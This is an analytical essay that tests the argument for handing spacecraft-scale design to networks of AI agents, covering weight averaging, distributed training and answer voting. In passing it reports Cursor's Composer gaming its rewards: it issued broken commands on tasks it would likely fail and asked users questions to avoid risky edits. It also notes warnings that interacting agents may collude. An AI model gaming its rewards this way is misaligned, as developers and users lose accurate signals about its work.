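# Superhuman capability from networked AI systems, and the case for delegating design to them

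## The argument for networked superhuman AI and the objection to it

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards an assigned goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that work on one task and exchange messages, files or answers. Some philosophers and AI researchers expect such systems to become more capable than any person, and eventually more capable than any human organisation. This expectation leads to the recommendation that people hand over to them work that is too complex for human minds, such as designing spacecraft. Critics reply that nobody has demonstrated this level of capability, so the recommendation is speculative.

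### The argument, premise by premise

1. People can connect AI systems to one another.
2. Connected systems pool their abilities.
3. The pooled ability exceeds human capacity.
4. Some designs are too complex for human minds.
5. Therefore people should delegate those designs to the connected systems.

Designing a spacecraft involves thousands of choices that depend on each other. A heavier heat shield, for example, needs more propellant, which needs a bigger tank, which changes the structure that the heat shield has to protect. Human working memory holds only a few items at once, but a network could put one agent on propulsion, another on thermal control and another on the structure, and pass every change to all of them within seconds. The argument is that such a network could settle on a design that no human engineer would have found.

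No author seems to have put the argument in exactly this form. The closest published parallel is a remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, relayed in Lifeboat Foundation's *Superintelligence* (2023), that building a space shuttle suits division of labour because different engineers can work on different components. However, his example shows a group of humans, rather than AI systems, doing what no member could do alone.

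In the argument's conclusion, delegation means handing over a task and the authority to make decisions about it. An engineer who runs an optimisation program and then picks one of the ten trajectories it returns has used a tool without delegating anything.

The four premises are about what systems and people can do, so the argument needs two more premises to reach its conclusion about what people should do.

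One is that people must be able to establish that the design is sound before a crew depends on it. This is in tension with the claim that the design is too complex for human minds. If nobody can follow the design, people have to check it through tests, simulations or inspection of one part at a time. That may work, since many solutions are far easier to check than to find, but someone has to show that it does for each kind of design. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists the lack of evaluation methods that work above human level as an open problem that could stall the improvement of AI itself.

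The other missing premise is that the systems will pursue what the people who commissioned the spacecraft want. If nobody specified repairability, a network given a mass limit and a budget could meet both with a cabin that the crew cannot repair in flight. Connecting the systems adds another difficulty. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that responsibility becomes hard to trace when many agents contribute to an outcome, and that interacting agents may collude or fail to coordinate in ways nobody could predict from the individual agents. Testing each agent separately is therefore not enough to show how the group will behave.

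### Pooling, and how to tell whether it helps

"Pool" can refer to three processes. In weight sharing, copies of one model learn from different data and merge the changes to their weights, the numbers adjusted in training. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, believes this lets digital systems share knowledge far faster than people can. In answer combination, several systems attempt the same question, and a vote, a debate or a selector produces one answer from their attempts. In division of work, each system does a different part of the job.

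Human groups do versions of this too. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the examples of a trivia team, which answers more questions than any of its members could, and a hospital, which treats more kinds of illness than any of its staff could. It also includes ten therapists, who see ten times as many patients as one. But no patient gets better therapy than the best of the ten could give. A network of agents might likewise produce a thousand spacecraft designs in an afternoon, none of them better than a single agent's best effort.

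The best-member test guards against this mistake. It requires a group to do better than its best single member working alone:

G > max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Here G is the group's score on a set of tasks, n is the number of members, and s₁ to sₙ are the members' scores when each works alone on the same tasks. The maximum matters because a group of one strong agent and nine weak ones can easily beat the average of its members and still do worse than the strong agent alone, in which case it makes sense to use only the strong agent.

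The test has a lenient and a strict reading. Suppose one agent solves 60 of 100 design problems, another solves 50, and at least one of them solves each of 80 problems. Under the lenient reading, the pair only has to solve more problems than its better member. A pair that solves 70 passes, but it may have done so only by sending each problem to an agent that could already solve it. Under the strict reading, the pair must solve problems that neither agent could solve alone. Tomašev and colleagues propose something close to the strict reading. They take general intelligence to have emerged in a network when it routinely solves tasks that no single agent in it can, across a wide enough range of fields.

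A fair comparison also needs matched compute, meaning the group and the single agent get the same total computation. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Morford and colleagues, 2025) attributes the advantage of collectives to greater resources: more sensory information, more memory, more processing capacity and more ways to act. The difficulty of coordinating these resources counts against that advantage. Ten agents may therefore beat one simply by doing ten times as much computing. The source of the gain matters to the argument because premise 2 attributes it to connection, though it may not matter to someone who only wants a spacecraft.

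*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter where Bostrom discusses such systems, makes the case that a single fast mind should match any group. A person who thinks ten times faster finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one. The group has to divide the task and communicate more, and it gains little if the task can't be divided. Diversity may still give a group an advantage, since its members bring different knowledge and approaches, though one fast system could also try different approaches in turn. Only experiments can settle whether current AI models do this.

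Research on human groups does not settle the question either. In most of the studies that AI Impacts reviews, groups outperformed individuals. Shaw found in 1932 that four-person groups solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer had caught them, which looks like real error correction. But four people are more likely than one to include someone who can solve the problem, so a group can outperform individuals in general without outperforming its best member. Adding people also did not always help. When Taylor and Faust had people play a form of twenty questions in 1952, pairs and groups of four beat individuals, but the groups of four did no better than the pairs.

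### Superhuman compared with whom

Premise 3 has the pool exceeding "human capacity", and that phrase has at least four meanings.

| Standard of comparison | What a system would have to beat in spacecraft design |
|---|---|
| One person | An ordinary adult asked to design a part |
| One expert | An experienced propulsion engineer, on propulsion |
| An expert team with its tools | A project team with its simulators, software and test stands |
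| A large organisation | A space agency and its contractors, over a whole programme |

The argument for delegation is most persuasive when it switches between the standards in these rows. One human mind is too limited to design a spacecraft, but the alternative to a network of agents is a space agency, or at least a team with its tools. Premise 3 has to meet those standards. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and doubt that "human scale" has a clear meaning, since human intelligence is already a property of groups. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy.

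Published definitions of superintelligence differ in this way. Bostrom's early paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. "An ensemble of networked computers" could qualify, but companies and the scientific community do not, even though they perform tasks that no individual can. Genewein and colleagues set a far higher bar for what they call artificial superintelligence, which should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem, and do so perhaps ten times faster. They restrict these imaginary experts to 2010 technology so that the experts cannot win by building a superintelligence first.

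Clearing this bar would not by itself justify delegation. Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter definition, under which the system working alone does as well as the system working with a large group of people, but they do not adopt it because it sets an even higher bar. People can still add something to a system that meets only the weaker definition. For example, a space agency using such a network would outperform either alone, even though the network outperforms the agency.

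Outperforming a large organisation is also a smaller achievement than it sounds. A commenter on the AI Impacts article points out that companies make mistakes that outsiders can see and that persist for years. If companies made no such mistakes, anyone could get the best nuclear plant design humanly imaginable by paying one under a good enough contract. A network could outperform such a company and still leave faults in a design that a human engineer would spot.

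### Who expects networks to exceed people

Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He separates three kinds of system: one that does what a human mind does but much faster, one that consists of many smaller minds, and one that is qualitatively better, as human minds are better than those of other animals. He calls the system of many minds a collective superintelligence. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *collective superintelligence* reproduces his definition, which requires that the system's performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". The word "current" makes present institutions the standard for comparison, and Bostrom thought that no existing collective would qualify without very great enhancement.

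Bostrom also says, in a passage quoted in Chen (2023), *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, that collectives excel at problems whose parts can be "pursued in parallel and verified independently". This is a problem for the delegation argument. If designing a spacecraft is decomposable, meaning that engineers can complete its parts with little reference to one another, then a human organisation can also divide the work, and the task is not obviously beyond human minds. If the parts are too entangled for human organisations to manage, a network of agents loses its main advantage, and its members spend time and computation and introduce errors as they exchange information and fit their work together. A proponent can reasonably answer that agents can manage more entanglement because they exchange information much faster than people, though this is an empirical claim.

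Another reply to the objection draws on Bostrom, who held, according to *Superintelligence 5*, that each of his three kinds of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. A collective might, for instance, design a single mind of higher quality, which would then handle the entangled problem. But what a network might one day build is not a reason to have the network itself design a spacecraft.

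In his 2019 model of Comprehensive AI Services, K. Eric Drexler expects superintelligent capability to come from many coordinated AI services, each with a bounded task, without the need for a unified mind. He treats agents as one class of product among others. This version of the argument supports delegation least, because a spacecraft team could buy propulsion analysis from one service and structural analysis from another and still make every decision itself.

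Tomašev and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, build on Drexler with their patchwork AGI hypothesis. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform, and argue that it may first appear as a network of agents, none of which is an AGI alone. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent coordinates the work and writes the final summary, a second finds the news and company filings, a third extracts the figures from the filings, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. Shared communication standards would let agents find and hire one another, and cheap specialists would undercut a single expensive model. A better coordinating agent might then suddenly make the whole network more capable, before anyone recognised that AGI had emerged.

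No agent in the financial example could write the report alone, but only because each lacked the others' tools. If one agent had the search engine, the document parser and the code interpreter, the example would no longer show any benefit from connecting agents. The hypothesis also depends on gaps in individual agents' abilities, and those gaps are shrinking. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models had a time horizon below three hours on software engineering tasks. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, meaning that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people that long. The more a single agent can do, the less a network can add. The economic argument still holds, since cheap specialists may stay attractive however good the best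 model becomes, but lower cost doesn't make a network superhuman.

*From AGI to ASI* starts from a later point, when agents are already at human level. That is a large assumption for anyone who wants to apply its argument to existing agents. The paper treats groups of such agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside more computation, new kinds of algorithm and AI that improves AI. Genewein and colleagues picture fully automated corporations, or markets of agents that coordinate through prices. They also think control could be much more centralized than people can manage, because an artificial chief executive could, in a fairly literal sense, talk to every employee and would need fewer layers of management.

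Genewein and colleagues say that emergence in multi-agent systems is "poorly understood". They suggest that human groups gain mainly from working in parallel and from the diversity that specialisation brings. Copies of one language model with different instructions can work in parallel, but it is an open question whether they can be anything like as diverse. Genewein and colleagues describe specialisation in present-day groups of agents as often superficial, and say the efficiency gains often come from parallelisation. They also leave open how to steer large groups and how to stop bad information from one agent spreading persuasively through the rest.

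Evans and colleagues are the most confident of the group. They think the familiar picture of a single godlike machine is almost certainly wrong. They argue that each earlier leap in intelligence, from primate social groups to language to writing and bureaucracy, created a new social unit without changing individual brains, and they expect the next leap to come from billions of people and far more AI agents. As evidence, they cite their own findings that a single chain of reasoning in two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, resembles a debate among several perspectives, and that amplifying this debate could improve the models' reasoning.

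This result counts against networking at least as much as for it. If one model can run the debate internally, connecting several adds less. Evans and colleagues also don't conclude that people should delegate design, and their essay gives no reason to let a network sign off on a spacecraft. In their account, people stay in the loop, and no single concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself. They want institutions for agents modeled on courts and markets, in which roles and rules keep each participant in check.

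### The charge of speculation

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in 2017 that the belief in superhuman AI rests on assumptions without evidence. He objected most to the idea that intelligence is a single scale, like loudness, on which small animals rank low, geniuses rank high and AI will soon surpass them all. Kelly called this idea mythical and likened it to the old ladder of being, which ranked every creature above or below every other. If intelligence has many dimensions, there is no single human level for a machine to pass.

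This objection to premise 3 only half succeeds. It counts against broad claims that AI will exceed human capacity in general, but the delegation argument could rely only on superiority at designing spacecraft, and anyone can compare the masses, costs and failure rates of designs. A person can also accept that intelligence has many dimensions without sharing Kelly's doubts, as Evans and colleagues do when they predict an intelligence explosion. Some of the missing evidence has since arrived, at least for particular fields. Genewein and colleagues cite machine-written mathematical proofs and an AI system that found and validated nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, though neither is evidence about whether networks can exceed large organisations.

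The network scientist Petter Holme challenges the argument for networked superhuman AI in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a friendly reply to the *Science* essay by Evans and colleagues. Holme observes that human groups display collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence, and that the two might at present cancel out. If so, agents that learned from human knowledge would face the same limit as the people who produced it. He cites the falling return on investment in academic science as a sign that collective intelligence does not simply grow with group size. He also distrusts forecasts from people with a stake in the outcome.

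Holme's evidence from science is weaker than it looks, because falling returns have more than one explanation. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, by his own count from four lists of discoveries, and blamed poor organisation. Another, who worked on graphene, replied that the easy experiments were gone. He had done one himself, published it, and could never do anything that simple in the field again. If science has slowed because the problems got harder, the slowdown doesn't show that large groups think badly. Holme admits that his own argument is an analogy with human society, says such analogies should stop, and concludes that "we don't know which of these narratives is true".

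Calling the claim speculative means that evidence for it is missing, not that the claim is false. Missing evidence counts against a claim only if someone has looked for it and should have found it. Evidence against networked superhuman ability could include a series of experiments in which groups of agents failed the best-member test at matched compute and did not improve as the groups grew. Holme does not claim to have such evidence, and he asks for a pause to find out whether networked systems have this ability.

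How much the lack of evidence matters depends on what someone proposes to do. Tomašev and colleagues want safeguards in place before a patchwork AGI appears, and a serious possibility is enough to justify that, just as a town builds flood defences without proof of a flood. The delegation argument would put a crew inside whatever the network designs, so the fact that nobody has shown the argument to be false gives it almost no support. Its proponents need to show that connection adds something beyond extra computing, that the network then beats an expert team with its tools at the design in question, and that the two missing premises about trust and aims hold for that design. The objection that this has not happened yet is easy to defend, though one good demonstration would end it. Claiming that it never will happen requires a reason why the gains must run out, for instance that coordination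 overhead always outgrows them, and neither Kelly nor Holme has supplied one.

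## Sharing what is learned by copying and averaging weights

People pass on knowledge slowly. A student of quantum mechanics has to listen, read and practise, because nobody can copy the connections in a teacher's brain. A digital model's weights are numbers, so anyone who has them can run the same model on another machine. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton argues that thousands of identical models can therefore study thousands of different datasets and share what they learned by averaging their weight changes. He thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, by Brown, quotes a stronger claim he made at a 2023 conference: "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it."

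The claim about averaging describes how developers already train large models. The stronger claim is not quite right, as one round of averaging shows.

### One round of averaging

Developers call the method data-parallel training. Each round has four steps:

1. Every copy starts with the same weights.
2. Each copy processes its own share of the data and computes how each weight should change to reduce its errors on that share.
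3. The copies exchange these changes over a network and average them.
4. Every copy applies the averaged change, so all of them are identical again.

As a formula:

θ_new = θ_old + (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_M) / M

Here θ is the full list of weights, M is the number of copies, and d₁ to d_M are the changes that the copies computed. With two copies of a model that has only two weights, a round might look like this:

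| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies at the start | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Change computed by copy A | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Change computed by copy B | −0.20 | +0.60 |
| Average change | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| Both copies at the end | 1.10 | 2.30 |

Only copy B's data affected weight 2, so averaging moved that weight half as far as copy B alone would have. With 10,000 copies, something only one copy learned would move the weights one ten-thousandth as far. Lecture notes published under the title *Hinton* describe 10,000 copies that each take a different course, average their weights, and then all know every course. That could happen over many rounds of training and averaging, especially if the courses have a lot in common, but not in a single round.

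If the shares of data are equal in size, the averaged change is the one that a single machine would have computed from all the data at once. Using copies therefore spreads the training of one model over many machines. That model should easily beat a copy that learned only from its own share. At matched compute the advantage is mostly speed, since one copy could work through all the data and end up about as good, but with a thousand copies' worth of data it would take roughly a thousand times as long.

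### A hundred bits against a trillion

Hinton often compares this exchange with speech. According to notes on his lectures, such as Teamday's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a sentence carries about 100 bits. On the Big Technology Podcast in 2026, he said that copies with a trillion connections would exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" (transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*). That is equivalent to ten billion sentences, which a person speaking one every five seconds without stopping would need about 1,600 years to say.

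This compares the amount of data sent, which is a poor measure of knowledge gained. Two copies that started out identical and studied the same data would compute the same change to their weights, so they could exchange a trillion bits and learn nothing from each other. But a short sentence like "the valve sticks below minus 40 degrees" could save a spacecraft, because the engineer who hears it already knows what the valve does.

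Compression also shows that learning isn't proportional to the number of bits shared. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion weights that independent participants trained together over ordinary internet connections. A blockchain-based scheme rewarded them for contributing computing power. Out of every 4,096 values in an update, each participant sent only the 64 largest, rounded to 2 bits each, along with their positions. That cut the data by a factor of more than 146, from 32 bits per weight to about a fifth of a bit. Participants stored what they left out and added most of it to later updates. The model's test scores were close to those of conventionally trained models of similar size. Had learning been proportional to bits, it would have learned less than 1% as much as a model trained with full updates.

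Hinton's broader point still holds. Even at a fifth of a bit per weight, a model with a trillion weights would send the equivalent of about two billion sentences, and people have no comparable way to share what they learn. But the ratio doesn't measure how much faster the copies get smarter.

### Which models can share, and when more copies stop helping

Averaging makes sense only if each weight does the same job in every copy. The copies need the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of layers and connections, and compatible starting weights. Two networks that start from different random weights can store the same skill in different places, so their average may be worse than either. A team of agents built on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can't share knowledge by averaging weights.

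Even compatible copies can lose abilities when they are merged. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes model merging as training separate copies of one base model on different data or for different goals, then combining them into one model that should inherit all their abilities. The copies drift apart during the separate training, and their changes can interfere. In the example, fitting one dataset required increasing weight 1 and fitting the other required decreasing it, so the average suited neither. Merging a propulsion specialist with a thermal specialist could therefore produce a model that is worse than each of them in its own field. Researchers have developed merging methods to reduce this interference, but developers still cannot assume that a merged model keeps all the abilities of the models it was made from.

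Adding copies also brings diminishing returns when they all train on the same kind of data. Each copy's change is a noisy estimate of the best direction to move the model, and averaging removes some of the noise. Once the average is accurate, more copies improve it little. A batch is all the data that the copies process in one round, and researchers call the size at which this happens the critical batch size. Above that size, the model learns noticeably less from the same total amount of data.

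*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula for this point that other researchers fitted to experiments:

B = 22.91 × D^0.47

B is the critical batch size and D is the total training data, both counted in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. B is about 390,000 for a run on 1 billion tokens and about 4.1 million for a run on 152 billion. If each copy reads 10,000 tokens per round, the smaller run can make good use of about 39 copies and the larger one about 410, so 152 times as much data supports only about ten times as many copies. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) also found that, in a model with 610 million weights, any particular piece of data has less influence on the model when batches are very large, which is a problem for the idea that all the copies know whatever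 one of them learns.

### Training across distant sites

Ordinary data-parallel training exchanges weight changes between machines after every step, so it needs very fast links. The research organisation Epoch AI calculated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that a single exchange for the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Training the whole model at that speed would take 5,000 years.

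DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids most of this traffic. Each copy trains alone for many steps, perhaps hundreds, and then compares its weights with the ones it started from. The copies average these differences, and a second procedure, the outer optimiser, uses the average and some momentum from earlier rounds to update the weights. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), this works much better than simply averaging the weights. Epoch AI reports that the original researchers could let copies train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance.

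Decoupled DiLoCo, a newer version from Google, lets each group of chips train its copy without waiting for the others. Each group sends pieces of its model to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived and sends the result back. The system divides the model into 24 pieces and exchanges each one once every 24 steps. Averaging shrinks changes that point in different directions. In the two-weight example, the changes have lengths of 0.40 and 0.63, but their average has a length of only 0.32. To correct for this, the system averages lengths and directions separately, which improved results as researchers added more groups.

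In tests with eight groups, Decoupled DiLoCo matched ordinary training on models with up to 9 billion weights. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports average accuracy of 64.1%, against 64.4% for ordinary training. In simulations, the method reduced the required bandwidth from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second. The team also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

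Covenant-72B shows that participants don't need to belong to one company. Up to 20 contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part overall. Exchanges took about 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of computing. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, the model scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, scoring 80.6% against 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues note that the models' data and training methods differed, so comparing these scores can't isolate the effect of distance. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023 and is far from today's best models.

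No one can tell what a weight update does by reading it, so updates from strangers have to be tested. The project used a validator that checked samples of the submitted updates to see whether they improved the model, and penalised participants who appeared to have copied others instead of training on their assigned data. The system also scaled each update so that no participant could dominate the average.

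It is less clear how far this approach can grow. Epoch AI estimates that training across eight sites instead of one reduces performance as much as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single centre to get the same model. Google's results suggest a smaller penalty, and its researchers say the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, but results from eight groups may not hold for 10,000. Letting the copies differ slightly from one another may help with the traffic. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) does this and reports much better use of computing power, with training results comparable or very close to DiLoCo's.

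Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet still used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models. Their computation was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends held, the gap would close in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts the trends will hold, because decentralised projects would have to assemble an enormous amount of hardware.

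### What agents share while they work

All of this concerns training, and most agents stop changing their weights once they are in use. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed systems should keep learning, but acknowledges that those trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) typically stop once deployed. One reason is that changing a model's weights undermines the evidence that it is safe to use. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) explains that a released model accumulates test results, security reviews and formal approvals, all of which refer to one specific set of weights.

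Agents at work therefore share text, files and stored records. Suppose a propulsion agent discovers that a valve sticks in the cold and notes this in a shared file. A thermal agent benefits only if it reads the file, and the note takes up room in its context, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. Details may also get lost as work passes between agents. A weight change takes up no context and affects everything the model does. But agents from different companies can all read the note, and an engineer can check or correct it, which nobody can do by looking at a list of changed weights.

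Sharing text can work better than sharing weights, even though text carries far fewer bits. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, using 109 tasks in four settings, including software repair and simulated laboratory work. They ran 16 copies of a small model on each task at once, all sharing the same weights and stored records. Without any learning between tasks, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Keeping records of earlier attempts in its context raised this to 49.4%, a bigger gain than updating the weights alone gave. Doing both brought it to 51.6%.

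No setting had more than 44 tasks, which is very little data for changing weights, so a longer experiment might have favoured weight updates more. Agents that relied on the records often skipped inspecting and verifying the current task, which is a drawback for engineering. Adding weight updates helped restore those checks.

A few systems do update shared weights from real use. The best documented is Composer, a programming model from the software company Cursor. Cursor announced the method in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of DS. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version for serious regressions and releases it. In one comparison, the share of the model's edits that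 stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

This is close to what Hinton describes, since one user's session can improve the model that everyone else gets. But the gains are modest, and the signal is noisy enough to require large batches. The sessions also don't exchange anything directly, because Cursor gathers the data and trains one model. Bad habits can spread to every user in the same way. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded examples with broken commands and so never penalised them. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor had to correct the rewards each time.

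Robots provide a second example. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) used the experience of 16 two-armed robots, including corrections from people, to improve one shared model, which reached an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends the idea to 96 robots. Operators label each attempt as a success or failure, then reset the scene. Some robots may run older versions of the model than others while learning continues.

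Networked AI systems can learn as a single system when they are copies of one model and someone runs a training process that collects, averages and tests what they learn. Connecting them is not enough. Sharing weights also makes agents more alike, which reduces the diversity a team is supposed to bring, and identical copies tend to make the same mistakes.

This kind of learning would be hard to use in spacecraft design. Composer usually gets a user's reaction within an hour of an edit, and it gets huge numbers of these reactions. A spacecraft may fly years after its designers make their choices, and few spacecraft share a design. Agents could practise in simulators, where feedback is fast and plentiful, but their shared weights would then absorb the simulator's errors, and every copy would make the same mistakes in the design.

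## Combining many answers by voting, debate and selection

AI systems that can't share weights can still combine their answers. This works with models from different companies and requires no training.

The simplest procedure is a majority vote. Each agent answers alone, and a program picks the most common answer. When all the answers come from one model, researchers call this self-consistency.

A debate also starts with separate answers, but each agent then reads what the others wrote and may revise its own. After a fixed number of rounds, often two or three, a vote or a separate agent decides the final answer. In a related method, mixture-of-agents, several copies of a model draft answers, further copies read all the drafts and write improved versions, and one last copy writes the final answer.

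In selection, the agents produce candidate answers, a checker scores them, and the system keeps the one with the best score. The checker could be a set of software tests, a simulator or another AI model.

Voting works only when some of the answers match. Ten agents asked to design a spacecraft will produce ten different designs with one vote each, so voting can only settle narrower questions, such as whether a tank will survive a given pressure. Selection can work for whole designs if there is a trustworthy checker to compare them.

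### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for voting in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two answers. Each voter is right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its probability of being right approaches one as voters are added. If p is below one half, that probability approaches zero.

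The chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N−k), summed over every k from (N + 1)/2 to N

Here N is the number of voters, k is how many of them are right, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of N. With eleven voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right whenever six or more are:

| Voters who are right | Probability |
|---|---|
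| 6 | 13.2% |
| 7 | 22.0% |
| 8 | 25.7% |
| 9 | 20.0% |
| 10 | 9.3% |
| 11 | 2.0% |
| Total | 92.2% |

A group that is right 92% of the time easily outperforms its best member if that member is right 70% of the time. But if eleven independent voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only about 25% of the time.

With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half of the votes. If 30% of agents calculate the right number and the rest make scattered arithmetic mistakes, the right number wins. But it loses if 40% of all the agents fall for the same trick in the question and give the same wrong answer.

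### When the voters make the same mistakes

Error correlation, written r, measures how much voters tend to get the same cases wrong. It is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they always fail together. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) use a simple model in which all voters are right or wrong together with probability r and err independently otherwise.

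If r is 0.3, the eleven voters in the example are right 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 92.2% = 85.5% of the time. With a million voters, the 92.2% rises to practically 100%, which brings the total to 91%. Under Condorcet's assumptions a million voters would almost never be wrong, but here they are wrong 9% of the time, and adding more voters wouldn't reduce that.

A similar limit applies when agents estimate a quantity, such as the mass of a fuel tank, and someone averages the estimates. The effective team size is the number of fully independent agents whose average would be equally precise:

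N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

With 100 agents and r = 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. However large the team gets, N_eff never exceeds 1/r, also about 3.3 here. The formula comes from survey statistics, where 100 people from one neighbourhood tell a pollster less than 100 people from all over the country. The formula is exact for averages but only approximate for votes. The eleven correlated voters have an effective team size of 2.75 and are right 85.5% of the time, but three independent voters would be right only 78.4% of the time.

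Copies of one model have correlated errors even if they never communicate, because they have the same weights and training data and usually get the same prompt. Developers add some randomness to the model's output, so the copies word their reasoning differently and sometimes reach different conclusions. But if the training data contained a wrong value for the strength of an alloy, every copy may have learned it. Adding votes then identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, but doesn't correct that answer if it is wrong.

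Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how quickly extra agents become redundant. The name refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, who found that people pulling on a rope each contribute less as the group grows. In their law, the correlation between agents can change with team size:

r = c × N^(−β), which gives N_eff / N = 1 / (1 + c × (N − 1) × N^(−β))

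The parameter c sets the overall level of correlation, and β sets how fast the correlation falls as the team grows. If β is 0, the correlation stays constant, and the effective team size cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the team. It grows in proportion to the team only if β is 1 or more.

They ran teams of 1 to 30 agents on hard multiple-choice questions and on maths problems, using mostly small open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Their main measure of effective size was the variety of answers a team gave. In debates, β was close to 0 on all three tests, so the teams had firm ceilings:

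| Test | Ceiling for copies of one model | Ceiling for a mix of three models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard (multiple choice) | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| GSM-Hard (maths problems) | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Parameters fitted to teams of up to five agents predicted the results for teams of up to 30 with an average error of 5% to 12%, depending on the model.

On the maths problems, thirty copies that each reviewed only their own earlier answers had an effective size of about 6, but debate cut this to 1.8. Accuracy was similar, rising from about 10% for a single agent by 18.2 points with self-review and 16.4 points with debate. When Bertalanič and Fortuna replaced the other agents' messages with answers to unrelated questions, the variety of answers was almost the same as with self-review. They conclude that the benefit came from taking a second look, and that the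 other agents' arguments contributed little or nothing.

Variety of answers is an imperfect measure, because agents that all know the answer ought to agree. One reasoning model answered 87.2% of the MMLU-Hard questions correctly on its own, and five debating copies of it had an effective size of only 1.02. Four of the five were therefore redundant, but not necessarily wrong. The researchers also measured how far agents were right and wrong on the same questions, and found firm ceilings by that measure too.

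### Whether a mix of models does better

The best-known argument for diverse groups is a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. It gives conditions under which a randomly chosen group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the individually best ones. Each solver improves the current solution until it gets stuck, then passes the solution to the next solver. In a large enough pool, the best individuals are nearly identical, so they all get stuck in the same place. A random group is more likely to include someone who can continue from there.

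The theorem requires that all the solvers judge solutions by the same correct score and that, for any solution short of the best, at least one solver in the pool can improve it. Reducing the weight of a bracket in an accurate simulator might come close to meeting these conditions. A factual question would not, since an agent can't improve an answer step by step if nobody can tell which answers are better.

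The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions. If someone can always improve an imperfect solution, a large and varied enough group can't get stuck. The group it is compared with is effectively a single solver repeated many times. The theorem therefore gives a reason to avoid a team of identical copies, but it doesn't show that varied weak agents beat a varied team of strong ones.

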